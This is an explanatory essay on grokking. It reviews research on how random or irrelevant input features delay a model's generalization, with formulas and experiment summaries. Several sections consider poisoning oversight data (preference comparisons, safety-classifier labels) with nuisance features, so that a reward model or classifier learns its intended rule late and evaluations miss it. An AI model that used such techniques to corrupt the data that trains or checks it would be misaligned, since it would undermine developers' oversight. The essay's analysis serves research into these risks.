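# How irrelevant features in oversight data could delay or hide generalization

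## Fitting the data before learning the rule

A machine learning model generalizes when it gives right answers on examples it did not see in training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Developers hope that a model which matches the labels has learned the rule behind them, and often it has. But a flexible enough model can also match every label by memorizing the examples. In some small experiments, models did this for most of a training run and began to get new examples right only much later, a change researchers call grokking. Inputs unrelated to the label can delay grokking further. Since people use labelled examples to train and check the behaviour of AI systems, an attacker or carelessly prepared data might be able to delay the learning of the right rule in this way, perhaps without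 testers noticing.

### Training data and held-out data

Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. The algorithm adjusts the weights using only the training data. Developers use the validation data to make decisions during development, such as how large the model should be or when to stop training. They save the test data until the end, because if they choose the best of fifty models by validation score, the winner's score is partly due to luck. Papers use the terms "validation" and "test" loosely, and "held-out data" covers both. Held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so a quirk of that source appears in both, and a held-out score cannot reveal it.

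*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy task in which a network fits its training examples before it learns the rule. The researchers generated random strings of thirty 1s and 0s and trained a small network to report whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. This rule fits in a table of eight lines, and the other 27 digits are irrelevant. Those 27 digits have about 134 million possible settings, and the network trained on only 1,200 strings, so almost certainly no two strings shared the same irrelevant digits. A model could therefore use those digits to identify each training string and look up its label. Early in training the network did something like this. It got the training strings right, did no better than chance on new ones, and had large weights on digits all along the string. Later its accuracy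 on new strings rose sharply, and by then the weights on the irrelevant digits had shrunk to almost nothing.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes two solutions that a model can learn, memorization and generalization. Both have low error on the training data, but only generalization has low error on other data. Something other than training error must therefore determine which one the model learns. In the task with the thirty digits, it was weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks a model's weights. This penalty favors the rule because the rule needs few large weights, while storing 1,200 strings needs many.

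### Grokking

The name comes from *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding those that encode the symbols. One table held division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The network trained on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries and had to predict the rest. Each number was encoded as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't indicate that 49 comes after 48.

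Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Validation accuracy hardly rose above chance before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss, a measure of error that also counts how confident the wrong answers are, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Many developers stop training when validation loss starts to rise, which here would have left them with a model that had memorized half a table.

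Power and colleagues deliberately made this run extreme by switching off weight decay, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. They found that long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalization. With more data, the training and validation curves moved together. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the entries in the training set, removing a further 1 percent lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent, while the time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. On one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95 percent of the table in the training set. The experiments had no separate test set, which matters little for a jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy but would matter for a claim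 about a model's exact score.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) measures the delay as the grokking gap, E₂ − E₁, where E₁ is the epoch at which training error becomes low and E₂ is the epoch at which validation error becomes similarly low. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The paper counts gradual improvements as well as sudden ones. Validation error may never become low, and *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) includes that case among four outcomes of training: comprehension, when a model fits the training data and generalizes without much delay; grokking, when it generalizes late; memorization, when it fits the training data but does not generalize; and confusion, when it fails even on the training data. In that paper, changing the learning rates and weight decay could move a run from grokking to comprehension.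 Pearce and colleagues likewise found that grokking disappears unless model size, data size and weight decay fall in the right range. The delay therefore depends on a particular combination of model, data and settings, so a developer may remove it by accident, and an attacker might cause it.

Four years of work have not produced an agreed explanation of grokking. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reviews 45 articles and eleven proposed mechanisms. It describes a typical run in three phases (memorization, a plateau, and generalization) and concludes that no single mechanism explains it and that several may act at different stages. Some of the disagreements are basic. For example, three of the papers it lists find weight decay necessary for generalization, and eight find it unnecessary. There is better evidence that models keep moving toward the general solution during the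 plateau, although accuracy is a poor measure of this progress. Pearce and colleagues saw most weights move smoothly from the memorizing solution to the general one while accuracy on new strings stayed flat, and the survey reports similar hidden progress in other experiments.

### Oversight data

Oversight data are the examples, labels, comparisons and ratings that developers use to train or check an AI system's behaviour. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe alongside blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot drafts two answers, and a rater marks one as better because its medical facts are right. Developers can use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores another model's outputs to guide that model's training. Or suppose a user asks how to read a former partner's private messages, and a reviewer labels the request unsafe. A safety classifier trained on many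 such labels then helps decide what the chatbot should refuse.

The makers of both data sets have an intended rule in mind, which is to prefer the accurate answer in one and to flag requests for help with harm in the other. The data contain only inputs and verdicts, not the rule itself. It is easier to check whether a network has learned division modulo 97, because anyone can compute the missing half of the table. Held-out preference labels are a weaker check on the intended rule, because they are further judgements from the same pool of raters.

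### Nuisance features and spurious features

A core feature is a part of the input that the intended rule depends on. Any other part is an irrelevant feature, and it matters whether that feature predicts the label. An irrelevant feature is called a nuisance feature if it carries no information about the label, and a spurious feature if it correlates with the label in the training data. The examples in the table are invented.

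| Feature | Preference comparison | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Whether the medical facts are right | What the message asks for |
| Nuisance | A random record number attached to each answer | A random session code at the head of the message |
| Spurious | Length, if raters in this batch mostly preferred the longer answer | Missing capitals, if most of the unsafe messages came from one forum where few people type them |

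A feature that is a nuisance in one data set can be spurious in another. Suppose session codes count upwards instead of being random, and a developer loads all the unsafe messages first. Low codes then predict the unsafe label, so the session code is now spurious, even though no attacker planted the correlation.

A feature that carries no information about the label can still help a model fit its training data, because the two will be slightly correlated by chance in a finite sample. Among the 1,200 strings of Pearce and colleagues, any one distracting digit should match the label about 600 times, give or take 17, and a model can combine many such small chance correlations. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, built a mathematical model of this arrangement, with a core feature that fixes the label and nuisance features that are independent of the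 label but still help to fit a finite sample. The chance correlations do not repeat in new data, so a model that relies on nuisance features does badly on held-out examples, where its developers can see the problem. Reliance on a spurious feature is harder to catch, because the correlation usually holds in the held-out data too, and the model scores well until someone uses it where the correlation is gone.

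The literature uses these words inconsistently. Miller and colleagues call their random added inputs "spurious", and so does the survey, though these inputs are nuisance features by the definitions above. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a nuisance as a variable that affects the data but is uninformative about the task. It also proves that one can always write an input as a function of its label and some nuisance independent of that label, so every data set already contains nuisance and an attacker could only add more.

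Papers differ on what counts as a spurious feature. *DDB* (2025) requires only a correlation with the label, and gives the example of celebrity photographs labelled blond or not blond. Most of the blond people are women with long hair, so gender and hair length predict a label that should depend only on hair colour. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) is stricter. During training, the feature must carry information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it must carry none. If the core feature already determines the label, no feature meets this definition, however strong its correlation with the label. The looser definition seems better for oversight data, since a model may rely on an easily learned correlate even where the core feature would have been enough.

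In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network to separate handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, using images in which colour correlated with the correct answer. The network learned to use colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit itself only later. Adding random noise to the images increased its reliance on colour, even though the noise could not distinguish the classes, so irrelevant features can make a spurious one more harmful.

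Irrelevant features can enter data by accident or by design. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Poisoning can implant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a square of white pixels in an image. Adding irrelevant features to a data set to delay generalization would also be poisoning, and the attack would succeed if the developers stopped training before the model generalized.

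### Four links

The worry about oversight data is a chain of four claims:

1. Irrelevant inputs lengthen the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.
2. This happens in large pretrained models as well as in small networks that start from nothing.
3. It happens when the training examples are oversight data.
4. Evaluation misses it.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that irrelevant inputs lengthen the delay. Miller and colleagues measured longer gaps as they added random bits to every input, a method they call concealment, and Gning and Dohmatob derived delays mathematically in a setting with nuisance features. However, the survey's table of general findings cites only Miller and colleagues for the effect of added features. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) reports a counterexample in which enlarging a structured set of features lowered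 held-out accuracy from 1.00 to near chance, with no late recovery. Extra features can therefore prevent generalization rather than delay it, which might serve an attacker just as well.

Unlike the networks in most of these experiments, large pretrained models start a new task with features already learned from enormous amounts of text, so they might find the core feature immediately. Pearce and colleagues thought the largest models might grok many things at different speeds, but they left the question open.

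There is even less evidence for oversight data. The survey's tasks include modular arithmetic, handwritten digits, molecules and film reviews, but no preference comparisons or safety labels. The closest task is sorting film reviews into positive and negative, which at least involves judgements about text.

Evaluation on held-out data easily detects a plain grokking delay. In Power and colleagues' experiments, validation accuracy stayed near chance for tens of thousands of steps, and no competent developer would have released that model. Evaluation would miss the problem only if something else also went wrong, such as the held-out data sharing a spurious feature with the training data, or the developers testing the model once and then continuing to train it.

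Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next, and no published experiment appears to have tested them all together. Such a test would require adding irrelevant features to real preference or safety data, training a large pretrained model on that data, and checking whether the model learned the intended rule late and whether the usual tests failed to show it.

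## Random inputs that lengthen the delay

To test whether irrelevant inputs lengthen the delay, an experimenter has to keep the rule fixed, add more and more irrelevant inputs, and measure the delay each time. Few people have done this, and the main measurements come from one group at the Australian National University. Their work builds on earlier experiments with sparse parity, a task that includes irrelevant inputs by design.

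### Sparse parity

The thirty-digit task of Pearce and colleagues was a sparse parity task with n = 30 and k = 3. In such a task, each input is a string of n random bits, and its label depends only on whether an odd or even number of k particular bits are 1s. The learner is not told which k bits matter. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the k relevant bits.

In this task, a learner that has found two of the three relevant bits but picked a wrong third will match the label half the time, exactly as if it had found none. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, use this property to explain why parity needs little data but a lot of computation. There are 9,880 ways to choose three bits out of 40. Each example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so about 20 examples nearly always contain enough information to identify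 the right one. However, algorithms that learn from averages over noisy examples, as gradient descent does, need a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n^k, where n is the length of the string and k is the number of relevant bits. Doubling the string to 80 bits raises the number of choices to 82,160. Adding irrelevant bits therefore greatly increases the computation a learner needs, but only slightly increases the data.

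Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined the hidden units of a network as it learned this task. Each string had 40 bits, three of them relevant. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on 1,000 strings. The network grokked, and its accuracy on 100 test strings jumped from near chance to 100 percent. To count the hidden units that mattered, the researchers discarded those with the smallest incoming weights and looked for the smallest remaining group that gave all the same answers as the full network. This group was large early in training and shrank by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy rose. In five runs, it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units.

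Those sizes make sense because the rule depends on three bits, which have eight possible settings, and a network can use one unit to detect each setting. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a version with six units, and a reviewer showed them one with four, which training never produced. The units in the final small group had ordinary weights for most of the run. Shortly before the jump, their weights began to grow quickly while those of the other units decayed. The researchers describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that computes the rule. They think the growth in weights probably causes the sparse subnetwork to take over, though they did not intervene on the weights to check. The pattern held with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant bits instead of three.

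Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues found a similar pattern by a different method in *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*. They examined the features a network effectively uses at each stage of training and found that the early ones did not generalize, while the later ones aligned with the relevant bits.

These experiments show a delay in a task with many irrelevant bits, but they do not show that the bits lengthen it, because Merrill and colleagues always used 36 or 37 irrelevant bits and never tested a much smaller number, such as ten.

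### Why more bits slow learning down

Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. Each kind solved the task in a fair share of runs. In these small cases, training time grew roughly as a power of the string length, and the exponent was larger when more bits were relevant. On longer strings, training time grew even more steeply.

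They traced the slowdown to the size of the learning signal. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much that would reduce the error, averaged over a batch of examples. At the start of training, this average is slightly different for weights on relevant bits than for weights on irrelevant ones. In a standard network whose starting weights are all +1 or −1, and for an even number k of relevant bits, the difference shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) as the string length n grows. The random error in an average over B examples shrinks only as 1/√B, so B has to grow roughly as n^(k−1) for the difference to stand out. With four relevant bits, doubling the length of the string requires about eight times as many examples in each batch.

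This also explains why accuracy stays flat for so long. The small differences add up from the first steps, but accuracy hardly changes until the weights on the relevant bits have outgrown all the others. For one simplified network, the researchers proved that on long strings the error stays at or above 49 percent for almost all of the training time. They could see progress in other quantities, such as the largest change in any weight since the start. They also ruled out random search, because it would sometimes succeed early by luck, and none of a million runs did.

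Most of these runs used fresh examples at every step, so the network had no fixed training set to memorize. Training and test accuracy were then low together, so a developer watching either would have known that the model had not learned. A grokking gap appeared only when the researchers reused a fixed training set whose size fell in the right range, as Pearce and colleagues also found. Irrelevant bits can therefore make the rule slower to learn without producing a gap. For a gap to appear, the model must also be able to fit its training data without learning the rule, and irrelevant bits may make that easier, as they did in the thirty-digit task.

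### Concealment

Miller and colleagues tested this idea on tasks that have no irrelevant inputs of their own. The tasks were six arithmetic operations on two numbers, modulo 7. Each number was encoded as seven inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0, for 14 inputs in all. The researchers then appended 10, 20, 30 or 40 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and trained for up to 1,500 epochs with a weight decay of 0.01. They measured the delay as the number of epochs between training accuracy first passing 95 percent and validation accuracy doing the same.

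The gap grew with the number of added bits in all six tasks. The researchers fitted the curve Δ = exp(al + b), where Δ is the gap, l is the number of added bits, and a and b are constants. If the gap follows this curve, its logarithm increases linearly with l, so the correlation between the two should be close to 1.

| Operation, modulo 7 | Correlation |
|---|---|
| x + y | 0.933 |
| x − y | 0.914 |
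| x ÷ y | 0.967 |
| x² + xy + y² | 0.959 |
| x² + xy + y² + x | 0.906 |
| x · y · x | 0.942 |
| All six together | 0.92 |

The p-values for these correlations are all far below 0.05. They are consistent with a sample of 15 runs per task, which would be three runs at each of five lengths, including zero added bits. The experiment is small, but six tasks all showed a rise, which seems very unlikely to be due to chance.

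The shape of the rise is much less certain. If the gap grew as a fixed power of the total number of inputs, which ran from 14 to 54, the correlation in the table would be 0.98 before any noise, higher than all of the measured values. These data therefore cannot distinguish exponential growth from a power law, and the results of Barak and colleagues on parity look more like a power law, at least for short strings. The two curves differ little between 10 and 40 bits, but they diverge widely for larger numbers. If every ten bits doubled the gap, a further 100 bits would multiply it by about 1,000. If the gap grew as the cube of the number of inputs, going from 54 inputs to 154 would multiply it by about 23. Miller and colleagues call the exponential trend likely and speculate that it is linked to the way volumes shrink in high-dimensional spaces. Gning and Dohmatob later derived exact delays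 for a simpler problem, in which the model does not have to search for the relevant inputs.

### What the models generalized to

There are only 49 pairs of numbers modulo 7, or 42 for division, which excludes zero as a divisor. Adding 40 random bits to the 49 pairs produces about 54 trillion possible inputs. A validation example can therefore be new because the network never saw its pair in training, or because it combines a familiar pair with new random bits.

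Miller and colleagues don't give the sizes of their training and validation sets or say whether the two shared any pairs. If validation reused the training pairs, a model could pass by memorizing 49 answers and ignoring the random bits, and "generalization" would mean only that it had learned which inputs to ignore. With some pairs held out, the model also had to learn something about arithmetic. The regression weakly suggests that some were held out, because it takes the logarithm of the gap even for runs with no added bits. If the two sets had been identical, the gap in those runs would have been zero, which has no logarithm.

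A network can answer a new pair correctly without having learned the full rule. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on an addition table, its accuracy on new pairs was above chance well before it grokked. That accuracy matched the share of test pairs that appeared in reverse order in the training set, so the network had apparently learned that x + y equals y + x and was recalling memorized answers. Two of the six operations in the concealment experiments are also commutative.

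A safety classifier that has learned to ignore session codes will give the right verdict on a familiar request with a new code, but it may still misjudge a new kind of request. The concealment experiments may have tested only the first case, which is easier.

### Complexity as an explanation

Miller and colleagues attribute the delay to the numbers of simple and complex solutions. They consider models trained to reduce both error and complexity. The measure of complexity depends on the model, and in an ordinary network with weight decay it is roughly the size of the weights. They assume that among solutions that fit the data, simpler ones generalize better.

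On this account, grokking happens when complex solutions with low error are easy to reach from the starting point and simple ones are not. The model quickly finds a complex solution, which leaves little training error to reduce. The penalty on complexity then becomes the main influence on the weights and slowly pushes the model towards a simple solution, provided there is a path along which the total loss never rises. Adding random bits creates many new complex solutions, because the model can use the bits to tell the training examples apart, but hardly any new simple ones, because the simplest solution ignores the bits. This makes the model more likely to find a complex solution first.

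If this account is right, the effect should also occur outside neural networks. Miller and colleagues tested this on a Gaussian process, which predicts the label of a new point mainly from the labels of nearby training points. A number called the length scale sets how far "nearby" extends along each input. They trained the model on a parity task with three relevant bits and 37 added inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Validation accuracy again rose later than training accuracy. The length scales grew for the 37 irrelevant inputs, which means the model was learning to disregard them, and shrank for the three relevant ones. When the researchers removed the complexity term from the training objective, the grokking disappeared.

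This is good evidence that the delay does not depend on anything special about neural networks. It is weaker evidence about the role of complexity, because in this setting training changes the measure of complexity as well as the model, and the researchers acknowledge that they saw no clear relationship between measured complexity and grokking. They also tested only one number of added inputs, so the Gaussian process experiment does not show that adding more lengthens the delay.

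They also measured complexity more directly, using a Bayesian neural network, in which every weight is a probability distribution and complexity is the amount of information needed to describe the weights. The network learned the parity of three bits with 27 random bits added. Error fell before complexity did, and validation accuracy rose while complexity was falling fastest. Starting points that led to longer gaps also kept the network at low error and high complexity for longer.

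They also tested the effect of the initial weights. A network with small initial weights starts out simple, so added bits should lengthen its delay less, and this is what they found. But they measured the delay relative to the time needed to fit the training data, and the networks with small initial weights took longer to fit it, which could account for some of the reduction.

The weakest part of the account is its notion of complexity. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) conjectures that parity groks specifically because a very sparse network can solve it. This explanation would fit the six to eight units of Merrill and colleagues better than small weights in general. Miller and colleagues accept that others have produced grokking with no explicit complexity penalty, and they present their mechanism as one of several routes to grokking.

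Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, offer a rival explanation of the delay. Ordinary gradient descent changes a network's weights quickly in some directions and slowly in others, so the network learns the rule late if the rule depends on a slow direction. They rescaled each update so that the weights moved at the same speed in every direction. This removed most of the delay on sparse parity tasks with up to 400 bits, although the irrelevant bits were still there.

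Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, treat the delay as a search. They studied tasks in which a network completes the multiplication table of a group, such as modular addition. They could calculate before training which small part of the space of possible representations the network would need. For the group of 120 permutations of five objects, that part had 16 of the 120 dimensions. When they confined the network to those 16 dimensions from the start, the median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150. They added no irrelevant inputs, so they did not test whether concealment works by lengthening this search. It plausibly could, in which case the complexity account might describe the same process in different terms.

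### A slower rise

Added random bits also change how suddenly validation accuracy rises. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, trained networks on parity with varying numbers of random bits. They fitted the same S-shaped function to training and validation accuracy, which gave a midpoint and a steepness for each. As the gap between the midpoints grew relative to the time needed to fit the training data, validation accuracy rose less steeply, both in absolute terms and compared with training accuracy.

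They offer a tentative explanation based on complexity. With few added bits, the network finds a simple enough solution while it is still reducing its training error, which happens quickly. With many, it gets there only later, through the slower effect of the complexity penalty. However, they found the same trend in a linear model with no penalty, so the explanation cannot be complete. Whatever the cause, more added bits lengthen both the wait before accuracy rises and the rise itself. A developer who tests a model trained with many added bits only once is therefore more likely to test it during the rise, when its accuracy looks mediocre rather than very poor.

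### Repeats from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies of sparse parity suggest that the delay is real but easily reduced. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, repeated the set-up of Merrill and colleagues, with the same 37 irrelevant bits, in networks with various added mechanisms, running each version 20 times. In one version, the average run passed 90 percent accuracy on the training data at epoch 9 and on the test data at epoch 50, a delay of 41 epochs. The delay was only 2 epochs, from epoch 12 to epoch 14, in a version with more of the mechanisms, including one that kept only 35 percent of the connections into the hidden layer.

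Leon also ran a task with far more noise. Each example had 40,000 inputs, all of them noisy, and only two directions in that space carried information about the label. The training set had 200 examples, with 5 percent of the labels deliberately wrong. Most of the better configurations passed 90 percent accuracy on the training data before epoch 100, but on the test data only around epoch 1,700. The delay therefore also occurs with continuous noise, although Leon did not vary the number of noisy inputs.

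Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, used 50 bits, 47 of them irrelevant, with 550 training examples and a deeper network. They looked for runs that stayed flat for at least 5,000 epochs and then rose cleanly and quickly to at least 95 percent. Only 24 of 508 runs qualified. Some parity runs show no delay at all, but a run could also be excluded because it rose too gradually or never generalized. The long delay followed by a quick rise was rare in this setup even with 94 percent of the input irrelevant, so an attacker could not count on producing it.

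None of these later experiments repeats the concealment study's central measurement of how the length of the gap changes as the number of random bits grows. That result still comes from only one modulus, one network size and four different counts of added bits.

### Random bits as an attack

The researchers in these experiments chose the task, the network and the training settings, and they added random bits to every example. At the strongest setting of the concealment study, 40 of the 54 inputs were noise. By contrast, an attacker who controls 1 percent of a data set can add noise only to that 1 percent, and the model may well learn the rule from the rest. It appears that no one has published the obvious measurement of how the gap depends on the share of examples with random bits.

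A careless data pipeline can put noise in every example, and in that respect it is closer to these experiments than an attacker is. Software routinely adds a random identifier to each record, and a developer might forget to remove it. But an identifier is easy to find and delete, and in a long text it is a far smaller part of the input than the random bits were in these experiments.

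## A solvable model of core and nuisance features

The concealment experiments leave open why the delay grows and where the growth ends. Gning and Dohmatob instead derived the delay mathematically for a simple learning problem they invented, which has one core feature, d nuisance features and n training examples.

### The data and the predictor

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is x₁ = εy, where ε is a small positive number such as 0.01. The d nuisance features, written as a vector z, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign of x₁ always gives the label, so a perfect rule exists however small ε is. Shrinking ε only makes the core feature smaller relative to the nuisance features.

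The model computes f(x) = uv·x₁ + z·w and answers with the sign of f. Training adjusts u, v and the nuisance weights w to reduce the average squared difference between f and y, with optional weight decay of strength λ. Since x₁ = εy, the prediction equals θy + z·w, where θ = εuv is the core weight. A model with θ = 1 and w = 0 predicts every label exactly.

On a new example, z·w is noise with standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of w. The model answers correctly unless this noise has the wrong sign and is larger in magnitude than θ. Test accuracy is therefore Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Accuracy is 50 percent when θ is 0 and reaches 95 percent when θ is 1.645 times ‖w‖.

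### Why the core weight lags

If u and v start equal and the training steps are very small, the weights change at these rates:

w′ = (1 − θ)a − (B + λI)w

θ′ = 2ε(1 − θ − a·w)θ − 2λθ

Here the vector a holds each nuisance feature's chance correlation with the training labels, the matrix B holds the average product of each pair of nuisance features over the training data, and I is the identity matrix. The first equation doesn't contain ε, so the nuisance weights settle quickly even when ε is tiny. In the second equation, everything that makes the core weight grow is multiplied by 2εθ. If ε and θ are both 0.01, that factor is 0.0002.

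The nuisance weights soon reach their best fit to the part of the labels that the core weight does not yet explain. The n labels form an n-dimensional vector, and d random features can reproduce only the part of it that lies in a d-dimensional subspace. On average, that part accounts for a share d/n of the vector's squared length, which leaves a share ρ = (n − d)/n that the features cannot fit.

Only this leftover error still pushes the core weight up. Without weight decay, the second equation becomes

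θ′ = 2ερ·θ(1 − θ)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. The core weight grows slowly while it is small, fastest at one half, and slowly again as it nears 1. The curve's time scale is ℓ = 1/(2ερ).

Nuisance features thus do two kinds of damage. They explain away the training error that would otherwise have made the core weight grow, and they add noise to every new prediction. Once they have settled, ‖w‖ is close to (1 − θ)√(d/(n − d)), so it shrinks only as the core weight grows. Putting this into the formula for test accuracy gives the core weight needed for a target accuracy p:

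δ = k/(1 + k), where k = z_p·√(d/(n − d))

Here z_p is the number for which Φ(z_p) = p, or 1.645 for a 95 percent target. The time to reach the target is about H·ℓ, with

H = [1/(1 − β)] · log[(1 − θ₀ − β)δ / (θ₀(1 − β − δ))]

where θ₀ is the starting core weight, log is the natural logarithm, and β = λ/(ερ) measures weight decay relative to the force that makes the core weight grow. If β is greater than 1 − δ, the core weight levels off below δ and the model never reaches the target.

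Gning and Dohmatob proved these results for large n and for ε small compared with ρ. They also simulated training with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, and the observed times agreed with the predictions whenever the model reached the target.

### A worked example

The figures below are calculated from the paper's formulas, not measured. They assume 400 examples, ε = 0.01, a starting core weight of 0.01 and a target accuracy of 95 percent. "Early training accuracy" is the level at which training accuracy settles before the core weight grows. The gap is the time between reaching 95 percent training accuracy and reaching 95 percent test accuracy, without weight decay.

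| Nuisance features | Early training accuracy | Time to target, no weight decay | Gap | Time to target, weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 300 | 50 | 330 |
| 200 | 85% | 510 | 160 | 590 |
| 300 | 96% | 1,130 | 1,100 | 1,720 |
| 360 | 99.9% | 3,100 | 3,100 | never |

Going from 200 to 360 nuisance features lengthens the wait about sixfold. Most of the increase comes from the time scale ℓ, which rises from 100 to 500. The core weight needed also rises, from 0.62 to 0.83, because it has to overcome more noise. In ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, which the paper also tested, 3,100 time units would be about 6,200 steps.

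The gap grows about nineteenfold, even more than the wait. With 200 nuisance features, the model cannot fit its training data well until it has learned some of the rule, so training accuracy also rises late and the developer can see that something is wrong. With 360, training accuracy passes 95 percent almost at once, and this is the run that looks like grokking. After 1,000 time units, its training accuracy is 99.9 percent and its test accuracy is 51 percent. After 2,300 units, the core weight is halfway to its final value, but test accuracy is only 63 percent. Test accuracy takes another 800 units to reach 95 percent.

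An exponential curve would fit the four gaps in the table very well (the correlation between their logarithms and d is about 0.99), although the true formula is not exponential and becomes infinite at d = n. This is another reason to doubt that the exponential trend in the concealment experiments would continue.

This delay occurs even without weight decay. Miller and colleagues attribute delayed generalization to a complexity penalty that slowly moves the model towards the rule. Here the remaining training error drives that change, and weight decay hinders it by shrinking the core weight along with the others. With a decay of 0.0005 and 200 nuisance features, the wait increases only from 510 to about 590. The target becomes unreachable at about 316 nuisance features, and with 360, the core weight levels off at 0.5 and test accuracy at about 63 percent. A weight decay setting that does little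 harm on clean data can therefore turn a delay into a permanent failure on noisy data.

The size of the core feature matters in the same way. In the simulations with 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, the model never reached 95 percent with a weight decay of 0.001. With ε = 0.1, it reached 95 percent at every weight decay that Gning and Dohmatob tried. The starting core weight has a milder effect, since the wait depends on its logarithm. With 360 nuisance features, starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 would lengthen the wait from about 3,100 units to about 4,250. The paper notes a similar dependence in another linear model, studied in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025).

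### As many nuisance features as examples

As d approaches n, the leftover share ρ approaches zero and the time scale grows without limit. Test accuracy also falls further behind the core weight. Suppose there are 40,000 examples and 39,500 nuisance features, with ε small enough for the nuisance weights to keep pace. When the core weight reaches 0.9, test accuracy is only about 84 percent by the formula above, whereas with 20,000 nuisance features it would be almost 100 percent. Because the nuisance weights are so large, θ has to get very close to 1 before test accuracy is high. This takes about ½·ℓ·log(1/ρ) longer than the core weight takes to reach any fixed level.

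Weight decay is especially harmful here. With 400 examples, 395 nuisance features and a very small ε, even a decay of 0.00001 kept the simulated model from reaching the target of 95 percent test accuracy. In the limit, the core weight can come arbitrarily close to 1 while test accuracy never reaches the target. A researcher who looked inside such a model and saw that the core feature was almost fully learned would be wrong to conclude that the model was about to generalize.

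With more nuisance features than examples, the nuisance features can fit every training label exactly. No error then remains to increase the core weight, so the model stops learning the rule. Weight decay slowly shrinks the core weight to zero, and test accuracy ends at chance. Without weight decay, the core weight stays close to where it started, however long training continues.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves a less pessimistic result for another linear model with more features than examples. That model does eventually generalize, after a delay that weight decay controls, and adding features hardly changes the delay. However, generalizing is much easier in the paper's experiments. With the usual 1,000 features, the correct outputs are so close to zero that always answering zero would give an average squared error of 0.001, and the paper counts any error below 0.01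 as success. Training mostly has to remove the effect of the random starting weights, rather than find a weak core feature among strong nuisance features, so the result gives little reason to think nuisance features are harmless.

*Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* reports a failure to generalize with fewer features than examples. Its features are regular waves instead of random numbers, and its weight decay is fixed at 0.01. Held-out accuracy fell to 0.91 at 0.64 features per example and to 0.51 at 0.86. It returned to 1.00 when the researchers switched off all but 1,089 of 4,225 features. The equations above could explain this failure, even though it looks different from delayed generalization, because they also predict permanent failure below d = n when weight decay is strong enough. Preliminary runs suggest that the long delay comes back without weight decay, which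 fits this explanation.

### Other linear models near their thresholds

A delay of this kind can occur even when every input is relevant. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear model to copy another linear model whose outputs depend on all of the inputs. The inputs were random and the training data had no errors. For r inputs per training example, with r below 1, they derived a delay of about

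log[1/(1 − √r)] / [2η(1 − √r)²]

where η is the learning rate. Going from r = 0.5 to r = 0.9 multiplies this by about 79. The cause is that a finite sample covers some directions in the space of inputs only thinly. Errors in those directions add little to the training loss, so training corrects them slowly, but they count fully on new data. Above r = 1, the sample misses some directions altogether, and without weight decay the model never generalizes perfectly.

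Levi and colleagues also warn that the sudden jump in accuracy may mean very little. Their model outputs a number, and they count an answer as correct when its error falls below a chosen threshold. The error declines smoothly, even as it crosses that threshold. This criticism applies less to Gning and Dohmatob's model, where the sign of an answer determines whether it is correct and the growth of the core weight does speed up. Still, neither model suddenly learns anything new when accuracy rises.

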